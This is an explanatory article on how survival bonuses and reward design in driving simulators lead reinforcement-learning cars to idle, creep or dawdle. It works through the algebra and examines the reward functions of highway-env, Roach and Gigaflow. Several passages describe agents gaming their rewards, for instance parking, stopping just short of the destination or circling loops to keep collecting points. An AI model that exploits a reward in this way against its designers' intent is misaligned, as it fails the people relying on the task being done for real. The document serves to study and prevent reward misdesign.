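# Survival bonuses and idling in reinforcement learning for driving

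## Rewards, episodes and survival bonuses in driving simulators

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Suppose the program drives a simulated car and earns one point for every second without a crash. The drive ends when the car reaches its destination, which takes 40 seconds, or when the simulator stops it after 300 seconds. A program that drives to the destination without crashing earns 40 points, while one that stays parked earns 300 if nothing hits it.

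A passenger would rank those two drives the other way round, but the program is trained only on the points. Parking is also safer. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a car's risk rises as soon as it starts moving, although it has to move to get anywhere. The point per second is a survival bonus. Some driving rewards include one under that name, and others include one inside a term designed for another purpose. Whether a trained car stops depends on how long the drive may last, how heavily later points are weighted, how dangerous driving is, and what else earns points.

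### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define a policy as a map from each state of the world to a probability for every action. An agent may therefore have a 90% chance of braking in a given state and a 10% chance of accelerating, and it learns what accelerating there leads to by sometimes doing it. For a car, an action is usually a setting of the steering, throttle and brake.

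A simulator advances in time steps, and at each step the agent acts once and receives one reward. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), a method for training driving agents, used ten steps per second in training. At that rate, a bonus of one point per step is worth ten points per second, so judging the size of a bonus requires knowing the step length.

One complete drive is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return. In most set-ups, later rewards count for less because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written gamma, once for every step of delay. With gamma at 0.9, three consecutive rewards of 1 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 instead of 3. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes gamma as determining the present value of future rewards, much as an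 interest rate does for money.

Jaeger and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. At ten steps per second, this reduces a reward ten seconds ahead to about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value, and a reward one minute ahead to about 0.25 per cent.

Discounting gives the agent a mild incentive to collect rewards sooner. Jaeger and colleagues gave no separate reward for reaching the goal sooner, reasoning that the discount factor already penalizes delay. That works when the car must drive further to earn the reward, but a survival bonus arrives wherever the car is, so the agent gains nothing by hurrying. Discounting narrows the gap between the parked car's 300 points and the driver's 40, but it cannot reverse the order, because the parked car collects everything the driver collects and then keeps collecting.

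Knox and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a publication omits the discount factor, the length of the time step or the conditions that end an episode. Without these details, readers cannot work out which policy the reward favours.

### How an episode ends

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reviews around 100 papers and lists the events that end an episode. The main ones are a crash, arrival at the destination, leaving the road or the planned path, and running out of time. One set-up allows 8 seconds to cross an intersection and another allows 300 seconds to finish a route, while others stop after 1,000 or 3,000 steps. Some researchers also end the episode when the car has barely moved for a set period, often 30 to 60 seconds.

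Each of these events stops a survival bonus. For a crash, this is intended, and designers often subtract a one-time penalty as well. But arrival also stops the bonus, so the agent loses reward by reaching its destination unless some other reward makes up for it.

Reinforcement learning software distinguishes two ways an episode can end. Termination is a true end, such as a crash, after which the learner counts future reward as zero. Truncation stops the episode for convenience, usually at a time limit, and the learner may still add an estimate of the reward that would have followed.

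*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used interface between simulators and learning algorithms, illustrates the difference between termination and truncation with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent may cross the line so fast that it would hit the wall a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race went on, which is somewhat slower but safer. The paper adds that Gymnasium's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not separate the two clearly. Newer libraries such as *Jaxnasium* (2026) return a separate signal for each.

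### Idling, creeping and dawdling

A survival bonus, or alive bonus, is a positive reward that the agent receives at every time step until the episode ends. The term is common in research on simulated walking, where *Learning to Locomote* (2020) defines it as a positive constant that the walking figure earns as long as it has not fallen. In driving, Delavari and colleagues describe a small reward for each time step without a collision and cite one paper for it. That single citation is probably a poor guide to how common the incentive is, because other rewards can create it too. For example, a car can earn a reward for keeping to the middle of the lane while standing still.

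Survival bonuses can lead to three kinds of behaviour. Idling is standing still when the road ahead allows driving. Creeping is driving far below the speed that the traffic and the limit allow. Dawdling is delaying arrival at the destination to keep collecting reward, for instance by stopping a metre short of the finish or by circling the block at normal speed.

A car idles when it stays still although it could safely move, for example when the light has turned green and the road beyond is clear. Waiting at a red light, behind a stopped lorry or for people on a crossing is not idling. Average speed alone therefore cannot show whether an agent idles, because it does not distinguish these necessary stops from times when the car could have moved.

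### Three simulators and one learning algorithm

Most of the evidence comes from simulation, because an agent that learns by trial and error crashes thousands of times before it drives well. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, with two small towns, one for training and one for testing. The simulator has traffic lights, pedestrians and other cars, and a drive can last for minutes. Jaeger and colleagues used a CARLA benchmark with routes between one and two kilometres long.

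nuPlan starts from real traffic. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, recorded 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore and built a simulator around the recordings. The agent takes the place of the human driver in a short scene, which in the work of Jaeger and colleagues lasts 15 seconds. highway-env is a much simpler affair, a collection of small driving tasks that run quickly on an ordinary computer. Its standard reward combines speed with a penalty for collisions.

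The simulators also differ in whether other cars respond to the learning car. Reactive traffic brakes for it or steers around it, while log-replay traffic repeats recorded movements regardless of what it does. Dosovitskiy and colleagues made CARLA's traffic reactive by giving its vehicles and pedestrians the ability to detect and avoid each other.

nuPlan offers both kinds. In its reactive mode, cars follow the middle of their lane and set their speed by a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model, while pedestrians and cyclists still repeat the recording. Karnchanachari and colleagues left those out because their behaviour is hard to model. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a later version of the benchmark, replaces the formula with a model that learned its driving from data.

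This difference can determine what happens to a car that stands still. In the recording, the human driver pulled away and the car behind followed. If the learning car stays put, the recorded follower drives into it, a problem Jaeger and colleagues note for log-replay traffic in general. Reactive traffic would stop or go round. Log replay therefore makes idling dangerous for a reason that hardly exists on a real street, and an agent trained with it may have learned to keep moving because of this artefact.

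Most of the experiments train the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between two phases. First, the agent drives for a while with its current policy and records what happens. Then the algorithm goes over that record several times, making actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less probable.

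PPO limits how much the second phase can change the policy, because a large change based on one batch of experience can ruin it. With the usual setting, the algorithm gains nothing by raising an action's probability above 1.2 times its old value or lowering it below 0.8 times. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any limit, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

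Small steps can leave an agent at a local optimum, a policy that every small change makes worse although a very different policy would be better. Standing still is plausibly one. A beginner that moves off slightly more often mostly crashes slightly more often, and it may have to drive badly for a long time before moving off earns more reward than standing still.

### Why designers add a survival bonus

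There are two good reasons to reward an agent for not crashing, even though it can also get that reward by staying parked.

First, the bonus gives the agent something to learn from at every step. Most of what makes a drive good or bad becomes clear only at the end, and Knox and colleagues describe how hard this makes it to tell which actions deserve the credit. An untrained agent never reaches the destination, so if it were rewarded only for arriving, its reward would always be zero and it would learn nothing. With a survival bonus, a five-second drive scores better than a three-second one, so the agent can start to improve.

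*Learning to Locomote* compared survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step on a simulated two-legged walker and scored the resulting policies without the bonus. A bonus of 1 clearly did best. With no bonus, even a basic gait was too difficult to find. When the bonus is too large, according to the paper, the algorithm exploits it and neglects the other parts of the reward.

The result only partly applies to cars. A walker has to learn to stay upright before it can walk, so rewarding it for staying upright teaches it part of the skill. A car doesn't need to learn to stay upright, and it can avoid causing a crash by never moving.

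The second reason is that negative rewards can give the agent an incentive to end the episode early. If the agent loses points for every second on the road, crashing may be the quickest way to stop the loss. Abouelazm and colleagues, following an example from Knox and colleagues, describe a car in front of a static obstacle. If the agent is penalized for lack of progress for long enough, the total can exceed the crash penalty, so the agent scores higher by driving into the obstacle.

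The Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a page of the documentation for the driving simulator highway-env, forbids negative rewards in most of the simulator's tasks because they may lead an agent to end an episode early by causing a collision. The simulator therefore rescales the reward to lie between 0 and 1.

The same page justifies the rescaling by stating that shifting all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged. That is true if every episode lasts equally long whatever the agent does, or if episodes never end. It is not true in general when a crash or an arrival ends the episode early, because a longer episode then collects the constant more often. If such a shift never mattered, there would be no reason to worry that negative rewards lead to early crashes.

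The opening example's 40-second trip and 300-second limit can illustrate the effect, assuming a crash penalty of 10 points, no reward for arriving and no discounting. One version of the reward subtracts 1 point per second. The other adds 2 points per second to that, for a net reward of 1 point per second.

| What the car does | Duration | Return at −1 per second | Return at +1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
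| Crashes almost at once | 2 seconds | −12 | −8 |
| Drives to the destination | 40 seconds | −40 | +40 |
| Stands still until the time limit | 300 seconds | −300 | +300 |

Without the added constant, crashing scores highest and standing still scores lowest. The constant reverses that order, and driving to the destination stays second. To make driving score highest, the designer has to add a reward that the agent can get only by driving. With the constant, that reward must exceed the 260 points that the car gives up by arriving.

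## How a survival bonus changes which driving policy is best

The parked car in the table above scores 260 points more than the driver, but that example leaves out accidental crashes and discounting. When both are included, one inequality determines whether driving or parking is better. The algebra in this section is original and uses the definitions already given, except for steps credited to a named source.

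### Driving against standing still on an endless road

In this example, a car is on a road with no end, destination or time limit. At every step it either stands still or drives, and it earns the survival bonus b either way. Driving also earns a progress reward g, but at each step a driving car crashes with probability h, the crash hazard. A crash incurs the crash penalty C and terminates the episode. We assume for now that nothing hits a standing car. To keep the formulas short, the car still earns b and g in the step in which it crashes.

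A car that never moves collects b now, gamma × b one step later, gamma² × b after that, and so on. The sum is its idle return:

b / (1 − gamma)

For a car that always drives, call the return V. In its first step it collects b + g − hC on average. With probability 1 − h it survives and is then in exactly the same position as before, one step later. So V = b + g − hC + gamma(1 − h)V, which gives

V = (b + g − hC) / (1 − gamma(1 − h))

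Setting V above the idle return and multiplying out leaves the condition under which driving wins:

g > h × (C + gamma × b / (1 − gamma))

The left side is what one step of driving adds. The right side is the chance of a crash times the total loss from a crash, which is the penalty the designer set plus all the future bonus the crash cuts off. The same inequality determines whether driving for a single step and then stopping is worthwhile, so driving in short bursts has no advantage.

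With gamma 0.99, b 0.1, g 0.05 and C 10, the lost future bonus is 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 9.9, almost as much as the crash penalty. Without the bonus, driving is better than parking if the hazard is below 0.05 / 10, or 1 crash in 200 steps. The bonus lowers this limit to 0.05 / 19.9, or about 1 in 400. A car that crashes once in 300 steps falls between the two limits, so the bonus changes its best policy from driving to parking. Its return is about 1.25 for driving and 0 for parking without the bonus, and about 8.8 for driving and 10 for parking with it.

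The discount factor matters a great deal here, as the same b, g and C show at three settings.

| Discount factor | Idle return | Future bonus lost in a crash | Hazard below which driving pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 in 218 steps |
| 0.99 | 10 | 9.9 | 1 in 398 steps |
| 0.999 | 100 | 99.9 | 1 in 2,198 steps |

Without a bonus, the limit is 1 in 200 in every row. Raising the discount factor makes the agent plan further ahead, but it also makes a small bonus a much stronger reason to park.

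At ten steps per second, 1 crash in 400 steps is a crash every 40 seconds. A competent driver crashes far less often, so on an endless road driving remains its best policy even with a bonus of this size. Parking is the better policy for an untrained agent, which crashes far more often than once every 40 seconds, and small training steps may leave it parked.

If g is zero, the inequality fails for any hazard above zero, however skilled the driving policy is. A reward consisting only of a survival bonus and a crash penalty therefore gives the car no reason to move.

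The comparison also assumes that a standing car is safe. If something hits it with probability k per step, as can happen in log-replay traffic, the comparison depends on the difference between h and k. When standing still is at least as dangerous as driving, any positive progress reward makes driving better.

### The hidden charge on every ending

The survival bonus doesn't cancel out, even though parked and driving cars both receive it. The theory of reward shaping explains why. Shaping means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn, and the risk is that the agent pursues those rewards instead of the intended goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards avoid this risk.

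Their method starts with a potential, a number that the designer assigns to every state, for instance a higher number the nearer the car is to its destination. At each step the agent receives an added reward of gamma times the potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Each state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so the added rewards cancel over a drive. A car that goes forward and back again gains no added reward overall. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other addition may change the best policy unless the designer assumes something more about the task. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975.

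The cancelling breaks down at the end of an episode, because the last state has no successor. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, wrote out the sum for an episode of N steps:

shaped return = original return + gamma^N × (potential of last state) − (potential of first state)

The first state's potential cannot affect the choice of policy because that state is the same whatever the agent does, but the last state depends on the agent's actions, so its potential can. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one worth 100 points and one worth nothing. If the worthless ending has a potential of 1,000 and the good one has a potential of 10, the agent prefers the worthless ending for any gamma above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero at whatever state the episode ends in fixes this.

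A survival bonus is a potential-based shaping reward with the same potential in every state. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of c / (gamma − 1). For a bonus of 0.1 and gamma 0.99, that potential is −10. The shaping reward on each ordinary step is then 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1, which equals the bonus.

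But the potential has to be zero at the end of the episode, which would make the shaping reward on the final step 0 − (−10) = 10. The survival bonus gives only 0.1 on that step, which is 9.9 too little. In general the shortfall is gamma × b / (1 − gamma), the same quantity that appeared in the inequality. So a survival bonus is equivalent to a harmless shaping reward plus an implicit penalty of gamma × b / (1 − gamma) on every termination. Müller and Kudenko conclude that shifting all rewards by the same amount can change the best policy in tasks that end, and note that an earlier analysis of constant shifts had missed the condition on terminal states.

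In the numerical example, a crash loses 19.9 points instead of 10 because of the survival bonus. Raising the crash penalty to 19.9 and dropping the bonus would put the same limit on the hazard. However, the bonus also makes arrival worth 9.9 points less, because arrival ends the episode too, whereas a crash penalty doesn't affect the value of arrival. Experimenters can use this difference to tell the two causes of stalling apart.

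A designer could cancel the loss of future bonuses by giving the car 9.9 points whenever an episode terminates, including after a crash. The limit on the hazard would then return to 1 in 200, the same as with no bonus, although rewarding a car for crashing looks perverse. The bonus would also have little purpose apart from its effect on learning. Giving the 9.9 points only on arrival removes the reason to avoid the destination, but a crash still loses the car 19.9 points.

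The agent is penalized with the loss of future survival bonuses only when an episode terminates. If the episode is truncated, a learner that bootstraps still counts those bonuses, because it adds its own estimate of later reward.

### Stopping just short of the destination

Suppose the road has a destination and the car is one step away from it. Finishing gives a return of b + g + A, or 0.15 + A, where A is the reward for arriving, and the car earns nothing afterward. Stopping gives the idle return of 10. Ignoring the small risk of a crash in the last step, the car should finish only if A exceeds 9.85. This threshold equals the 9.9 in future survival bonuses that the car loses by finishing, minus the 0.05 progress reward for the last step.

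This calculation doesn't depend on the crash hazard, so a better driver has the same reason to stop. Until the car nears its destination, each step of driving is still worthwhile as long as the hazard is below 1 in 398. With a smaller arrival reward, the best policy is therefore to drive the whole route well and stop just before arriving. This car would score almost perfectly on route completion, the percentage of the planned route covered, but it would never deliver its passenger.

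With no time limit, the best policy is either to finish at once or never to finish. If X is the total reward for the final step, waiting one step first changes the return from X to b + gamma × X, where b is the survival bonus per step and gamma is the discount factor. This is an improvement whenever X is below b / (1 − gamma), and if waiting one step improves the return, waiting each additional step improves it again.

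The required arrival reward is even higher if the car can keep earning g without making progress along the route, as it can when g rewards speed instead of distance. Circling the block then earns 0.15 per step forever, which is worth 15, so the arrival reward must exceed 14.85.

The same structure appears in a standard teaching example, where an agent must balance a bicycle and ride it to a distant goal, and the designer adds a reward for staying upright. According to lecture notes from Brown University (2024), the accumulated balancing reward may outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. If turning towards the goal carries some risk of falling, the best policy may be to ride in circles. According to the notes, scaling the two rewards carefully might solve this but is tricky in practice. Based on the formulas above, one reason may be that the right scale depends on the discount factor as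 well as on the rewards.

### Dawdling up to a deadline

Without discounting, an endless stream of bonuses adds up to infinity, so the episode needs a deadline. Suppose the episode ends after at most T steps, and the car can reach its destination sooner. If it arrives on step k, its return is k × b, plus the total progress reward for the route, plus A. The last two amounts don't depend on k, so the car maximizes its return by arriving on step T.

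A large enough arrival reward gets the car to its destination, but no fixed amount makes prompt arrival the best policy, because early and late arrivals both receive it. On the 40-second trip with a 300-second limit and a survival bonus of 1 point per second, an arrival reward of 261 gives a car that drives promptly 301 points, compared with 300 for a parked car. But a car that waits and arrives in the last second earns 561. With an arrival reward of 10,000, waiting still earns more, by 10,300 points to 10,040.

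Discounting changes this because an arrival reward loses value with every step of delay. Once the reward for the final step exceeds b / (1 − gamma), each step of delay loses more than the bonus it adds. Below that level, if there is a deadline, the best policy is to wait and finish on the last step before it rather than never finish. With the earlier numbers, an arrival reward of 5, and 100 steps left, finishing at once is worth 5.15, never finishing about 6.3, and finishing on the last step about 8.2.

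These results assume that waiting is safe and that the agent knows how much time is left. An agent that does not know this has to guess when to finish and may well miss the deadline. A tight deadline can also reduce idling, because it leaves little bonus to collect by waiting. With 50 seconds for the 40-second trip, waiting gains at most 10 points.

### Creeping

So far the car could only drive or stand still. A real car can also vary its speed, so a survival bonus can make it drive more slowly without making it stop.

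Return to the endless road and let the car pick a constant speed v in metres per second. Let the progress reward be 0.01v per step and the crash hazard 0.00001v² per step, so that doubling the speed doubles the progress and quadruples the risk. These figures are invented for illustration. Keep gamma at 0.99 and the crash penalty at 10. The return at speed v is then

V = (b + 0.01v − 0.0001v²) / (0.01 + 0.0000099v²)

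The best speed is the one at which going slightly faster adds as much progress reward as it costs in risk. Setting the two equal gives

best speed = 500 / (C + gamma × V)

The term in brackets is again the total loss from a crash, which is the penalty plus the discounted future reward that the car no longer receives. A survival bonus increases that future reward, so it lowers the best speed.

| Bonus per step | Best speed | Crash hazard at that speed | Return at that speed | Idle return |
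|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.2 m/s (84 km/h) | 1 in 185 steps | 11.6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 17.5 m/s (63 km/h) | 1 in 326 steps | 18.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) | about 1 in 4,950 steps | 102.2 | 100 |

With a bonus of 1, the best policy is to drive about as fast as a bicycle, which gives a return of 102.2. Never setting off gives 100, and driving at 23.2 metres per second, the best speed without a bonus, gives only about 77.

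The car creeps instead of stopping because, near standstill, the hazard is tiny and rises slowly with speed, while the progress reward rises in proportion to speed. Moving a little is therefore always better than stopping. This depends on the assumed shape of the hazard. If the hazard were proportional to speed, slowing down would not make a metre of road any safer, and the best choice would be either full speed or standing still.

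Creeping may be harder to recognise as a fault than parking. The car moves, follows its lane and rarely hits anything, so its low speed can look like caution. It is caution in a sense, but the size of the bonus and the discount factor determine how cautious the car is, and the designer may have chosen neither with speed in mind.

### Why the constant does no harm when nothing ends

All of these effects occur because ending an episode forfeits the bonuses that would have followed. If episodes never terminate, a constant reward of b per step adds b / (1 − gamma) to every policy's return and does not change their ranking.

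A published highway task comes close to this ideal. In *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to choose lanes on a simulated 1,000-metre, three-lane circular road. At each step the reward is 1, minus the relative gap between the car's speed and its desired speed, minus 0.01 if the agent chooses a lane change. In this formula, the 1 looks like a large survival bonus.

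Knox and colleagues describe a task with no time limit or terminal state, two-second steps, and a gamma of 0.99. They judged collisions apparently impossible because a safety module overrides dangerous lane changes and keeps the distance to the car ahead. The constant therefore adds 1 / 0.01 = 100 to every policy's return and doesn't change which policy is best. If something could end the episode, the agent would then lose later bonuses with a discounted value of 99. The agent could hardly park anyway, because it can only keep its lane or move left or right, and a separate controller sets the speed.

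The formula also gives a parked car no reward, because at zero speed the gap equals the whole desired speed and the penalty exactly cancels the 1. Up to the desired speed, the reward is the car's speed as a fraction of the desired speed. In a task with crashes and a destination, this formula would still give no reward for parking, but a car driving at the desired speed would get 1 point for every step it had not arrived. Removing the constant would not help, because every reward would then be zero or negative, which would bring back the incentive to crash early.

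Even on the endless road, a constant can affect how fast an agent learns. Many algorithms keep an estimate of the return that follows each action, and Müller and Kudenko describe a constant shift as equivalent to starting with higher or lower estimates. They tested different starting estimates in a simulated 25-by-25 grid, where an agent with shaping rewards had to find the opposite corner. The agent learned quickly when all estimates started at zero, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.

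### When people hand out the rewards

The clearest experimental test of the hidden penalty comes from outside driving research. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied agents that learn from a person who watches them and presses one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1). Of 46 trainers in earlier experiments, 45 gave more reward than punishment and one gave equal amounts, even though some were teaching agents that played Tetris very badly.

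In a task that ends at a goal, this generosity works much like a survival bonus. If an agent can collect positive reward on each lap of a loop, reaching the goal ends that reward. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. By the same formula as the idle return, a loop that gives an average reward of 0.5 per step has a return of 50 at gamma 0.99. With no discounting, its return is infinite, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can match it.

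To test this, the researchers took models of the reward that 19 people had given while teaching a simulated car to climb out of a valley by rocking back and forth between two hills. They trained new agents on each model with different discount factors (gamma), stopping each attempt after 400 steps. All 19 models produced the worst possible result at a gamma of 1, and 18 did at 0.99. The researchers watched the agents from five of the models at a gamma of 1, and each was going round in circles. The agents that did worst at the task generally collected the most reward, so the learning algorithm was successfully maximizing reward.

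The trainers had taught agents that maximized only immediate reward, and they might have taught differently if the agents had also counted future reward. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which 42 people each taught an agent with a fixed discount factor (gamma) to cross a small maze. Success again fell as gamma rose. At gamma 0.99 and 1, most trainers adapted by punishing more than they rewarded, but often not enough. In 35 of the 42 cases, the final reward model contained a loop with positive reward.

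According to the theory, the problem should shrink if reaching the goal doesn't end the episode. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) also tested this, by changing the maze so that an agent that reached the goal returned to the start and its future rewards still counted. Performance was then generally high for every discount factor (gamma) below 1, and no longer depended on gamma. An agent with a gamma of 0.99, which had done badly when the goal ended the episode, learned the task well.

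Human reward differs from a constant bonus because people respond to what the agent does, and crossing a maze carries no risk of a crash. The comparison is still a good test of the effect of losing future reward on arrival. The maze stayed the same, and the reason to avoid the goal largely disappeared when reaching it no longer ended the episode.

Making the task never end was a less complete fix for weaker learners. The agent in that experiment could recalculate the value of every square in the maze about 40 times per step, and a car in city traffic could not do the equivalent. Knox and Stone also tested agents that, like many practical algorithms, mostly update their estimates for situations close to the current one. These agents did worse even when the task never ended, apparently because positive reward nearby kept them from exploring as far as the goal.

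## Driving rewards that pay a car for standing still

The highway reward of Huegle and colleagues contains a constant 1 that looks like a survival bonus, but a parked car gets nothing from it. Other rewards give a stationary car points at every step, even though they contain nothing their designers call a survival bonus.

Jaeger and colleagues deliberately added a survival bonus for nuPlan, and the CARLA review by Delavari and colleagues lists a small reward for each step without a collision. In the other reward functions examined here, any reward for a stationary car comes from a less obvious source: a rescaling, a target speed that drops to zero, a lane-keeping term or a learned score for human-like behaviour.

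A short calculation shows how much a reward function gives a car for standing still. Evaluating the formula for a stationary car gives its reward per step, which is the b of the earlier inequality. Doing the same for a car that drives well gives b + g, so g is what driving adds. The size of b matters only relative to g and the crash penalty, because multiplying the whole reward by 10 changes no decision.

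### Rescaling in highway-env

In the standard motorway task, the source code of highway-env first adds up three amounts. A collision contributes −1. The car's lane contributes between 0 in the leftmost lane and 0.1 in the rightmost. Speed contributes nothing at 20 metres per second and 0.4 at 30, with a straight line in between. With these default weights the sum, r, runs from −1 to 0.5, and the code then converts it to a scale from 0 to 1:

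reward = (r + 1) / 1.5

A car that drives safely at 20 metres per second has an r of 0 in the left lane and 0.1 in the right lane, which rescaling turns into 0.67 and 0.73 per step. At 30 metres per second, the rescaled rewards are 0.93 and 1. The speed term is flat below 20 metres per second, so a car standing still on the motorway would also earn 0.67 to 0.73 per step, provided the action settings let it stop. In the right lane, rescaling raises the slow car's reward from a fifth of the fast car's to almost three quarters.

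The rescaling can also make the reward for the step in which the car crashes positive. A car that crashes at full speed in the right lane has an r of −0.5, which becomes 0.33. Most of the deterrent therefore comes from the episode ending.

Because crashes end episodes, this shift can change the best policy, although the Farama Foundation claims it cannot. We can calculate how much it matters from the default weights. An episode lasts at most 40 seconds, or 40 steps at one decision per second. Suppose a slow car in the right lane never crashes, while a fast car in the same lane crashes with probability h at each step.

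The slow car collects 40 × 0.733 = 29.3 points. The fast car collects 40 points if it survives, and on average

(1 − 2h/3) × (1 − (1 − h)^40) / h

Under the rescaled reward, the slow and fast cars earn the same return at a crash hazard of about 1.6 per cent per step. Under the original r, the slow car collects 4 points, and the fast car matches it at a hazard of about 9.9 per cent. A driver whose hazard lies between those figures should drive fast under the original reward and slowly under the rescaled one. This difference comes entirely from adding 1 to the reward, not from dividing by 1.5.

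The shift arguably improves this reward. At a crash risk of 9.9 per cent per step, the fast car crashes in about 98 per cent of its episodes, yet under the original reward it still scores the same as a car that never crashes. A collision penalty of 1 is too small when each fast step adds 0.4. The added constant compensates by rewarding survival, although even at the new limit the fast car crashes in nearly half its episodes.

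The calculation includes only the rewards within the 40 seconds. Because highway-env treats the time limit as a truncation, a learner that bootstraps also counts the rewards it expects afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the endless-road inequality, the limit for the rescaled reward falls to 1 crash in about 275 steps, compared with 1 in about 27 for the original reward. The agent is far more cautious under the rescaled reward, but a reader could not see this from the list of weights.

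### Matching a target speed

City driving needs a reward that allows for necessary stops. In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained a CARLA agent to drive from camera images and rewarded it for staying close to a target speed. The target is 40 kilometres per hour on a clear road and falls steadily to zero as the car nears a red light or an obstacle. The agent earns 1 point per step at the target speed, and the reward falls to zero as its speed moves further above or below the target.

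Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, adopted this reward for Roach, an agent that they trained to serve as a teacher for other driving programs. They wrote the speed term out, with speeds in metres per second:

speed reward = 1 − |speed − target speed| / 6

The highest target is 6 metres per second, about 22 kilometres per hour. A stopped car's income depends entirely on the target:

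- At a red light, right at the line, the target is 0 and the stopped car earns 1 per step.
- When the light turns green and the road beyond is clear, the target returns to 6 and the stopped car earns 0.
- On an open road the target is also 6, and the stopped car again earns 0.
- Where a detected obstacle has lowered the target to 3, the stopped car earns 0.5.

A well-driven car earns 1 in each of these cases, and the remaining terms can only lower the reward. Zhang and colleagues deduct 0.5 for each metre between the car and the centre of its route, 1 for each radian its heading is off, and 0.1 for a noticeable change of steering. A stationary car loses nothing if it is centred, points the right way and keeps its steering steady.

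On the open road, this reward contains no survival bonus, although the formula begins with a 1. Roach's penalty for a crash at 6 metres per second is 7 points, one fixed and one for each metre per second. Driving adds 1 point per step and standing still adds nothing, so driving is the better choice as long as the car crashes less than once in seven steps. Roach takes ten steps per second, so seven steps last 0.7 seconds, and even a very poor driver crashes less often than that.

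The reward for waiting at a red light is deliberate and useful. When Toromanoff and colleagues kept the target speed constant, so that braking for a light no longer earned any reward, their agent passed only 31 per cent of traffic lights without an infraction. The other agents in the same comparison passed at least 98 per cent. A reward that treated all stationary cars alike would discourage these necessary stops.

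The problem arises when the obstacle ahead isn't going to move. Behind a broken-down lorry the target speed is zero, so a waiting car earns the full point at every step, and it can earn no more than that per step after driving round the lorry. In the inequality, b is 1 and g is at most zero, so waiting is better at any crash hazard above zero. Both teams end the episode when a car gets stuck, but Toromanoff and colleagues exempt cars standing behind an obstacle, as this one is.

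Roach's target speed depends on hand-written rules for detecting obstacles. A false detection has the same effect as a real lorry and rewards the car for slowing down on a clear road. Zhang and colleagues recognised this and traced their agent's habit of slowing for cars in neighbouring motorway lanes to false detections. They recommended either a better detector or a reward that doesn't use one.

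Speed-matching could also reward dawdling if the episode ended on arrival, because a perfectly driven car would lose 99 points of discounted future reward at gamma 0.99. Neither team's agent has this incentive in training, because Toromanoff and colleagues pick a random direction at each intersection, and Zhang and colleagues give the car a new destination as soon as it reaches the old one. Anyone who uses the formula in a task that ends on arrival has to add a reward for arriving.

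A later CARLA system adds pay for distance. Li, Jia and colleagues, in *Think2Drive*, trained an agent largely inside a learned model of the simulator, with this reward:

reward = speed term + a × distance covered along the route + b₁ × deviation term + c × steering term

Here a, b₁ and c are weights. The deviation term is a penalty that grows with distance from the lane centre, and the steering term discourages abrupt changes. The speed term rewards keeping a safe speed, given the type and distance of other objects. The main text describes the speed term only in words, so the exact reward for a stationary car is unclear. If the term works like Roach's, the car gets 1 at a red light and 0 on an open road.

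With the distance term, a car waiting behind the broken-down lorry collects only the speed term, while a car that gets past also collects distance, so g is positive again. Whether g is large enough depends on the weight of the distance term and on how dangerous overtaking is. Li and colleagues mention a related imbalance in training data, because at ten decisions per second, a ten-second red light produces 100 consecutive frames from which the agent learns little. Under Roach's formula, each of those frames would earn a full point.

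### Lane-keeping pay in self-play

In self-play, the same policy drives all or most of the simulated cars, so it learns in traffic made up of copies of itself. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy this way over 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow. Other groups have adopted the approach, and *Pictura* (2026) extends it from policies that take lists of nearby objects as input to policies that take rendered camera images.

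Gigaflow's reward is the sum of nine terms. The agent gains points for reaching waypoints along its route, staying centred in its lane, pointing along the lane and moving forward. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing and crossing a stop line at a red light. It also loses a small amount at every time step. A car can earn the lane-centring and alignment rewards without moving.

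Cusumano-Towner and colleagues switch off the time penalty while the car is stationary, because they want agents to wait at lights and intersections. A standing car thus avoids a penalty that a moving car receives, which makes standing still relatively more rewarding, as a small bonus would. The forward-motion term has the opposite effect, and the team found that it helped prevent gridlock.

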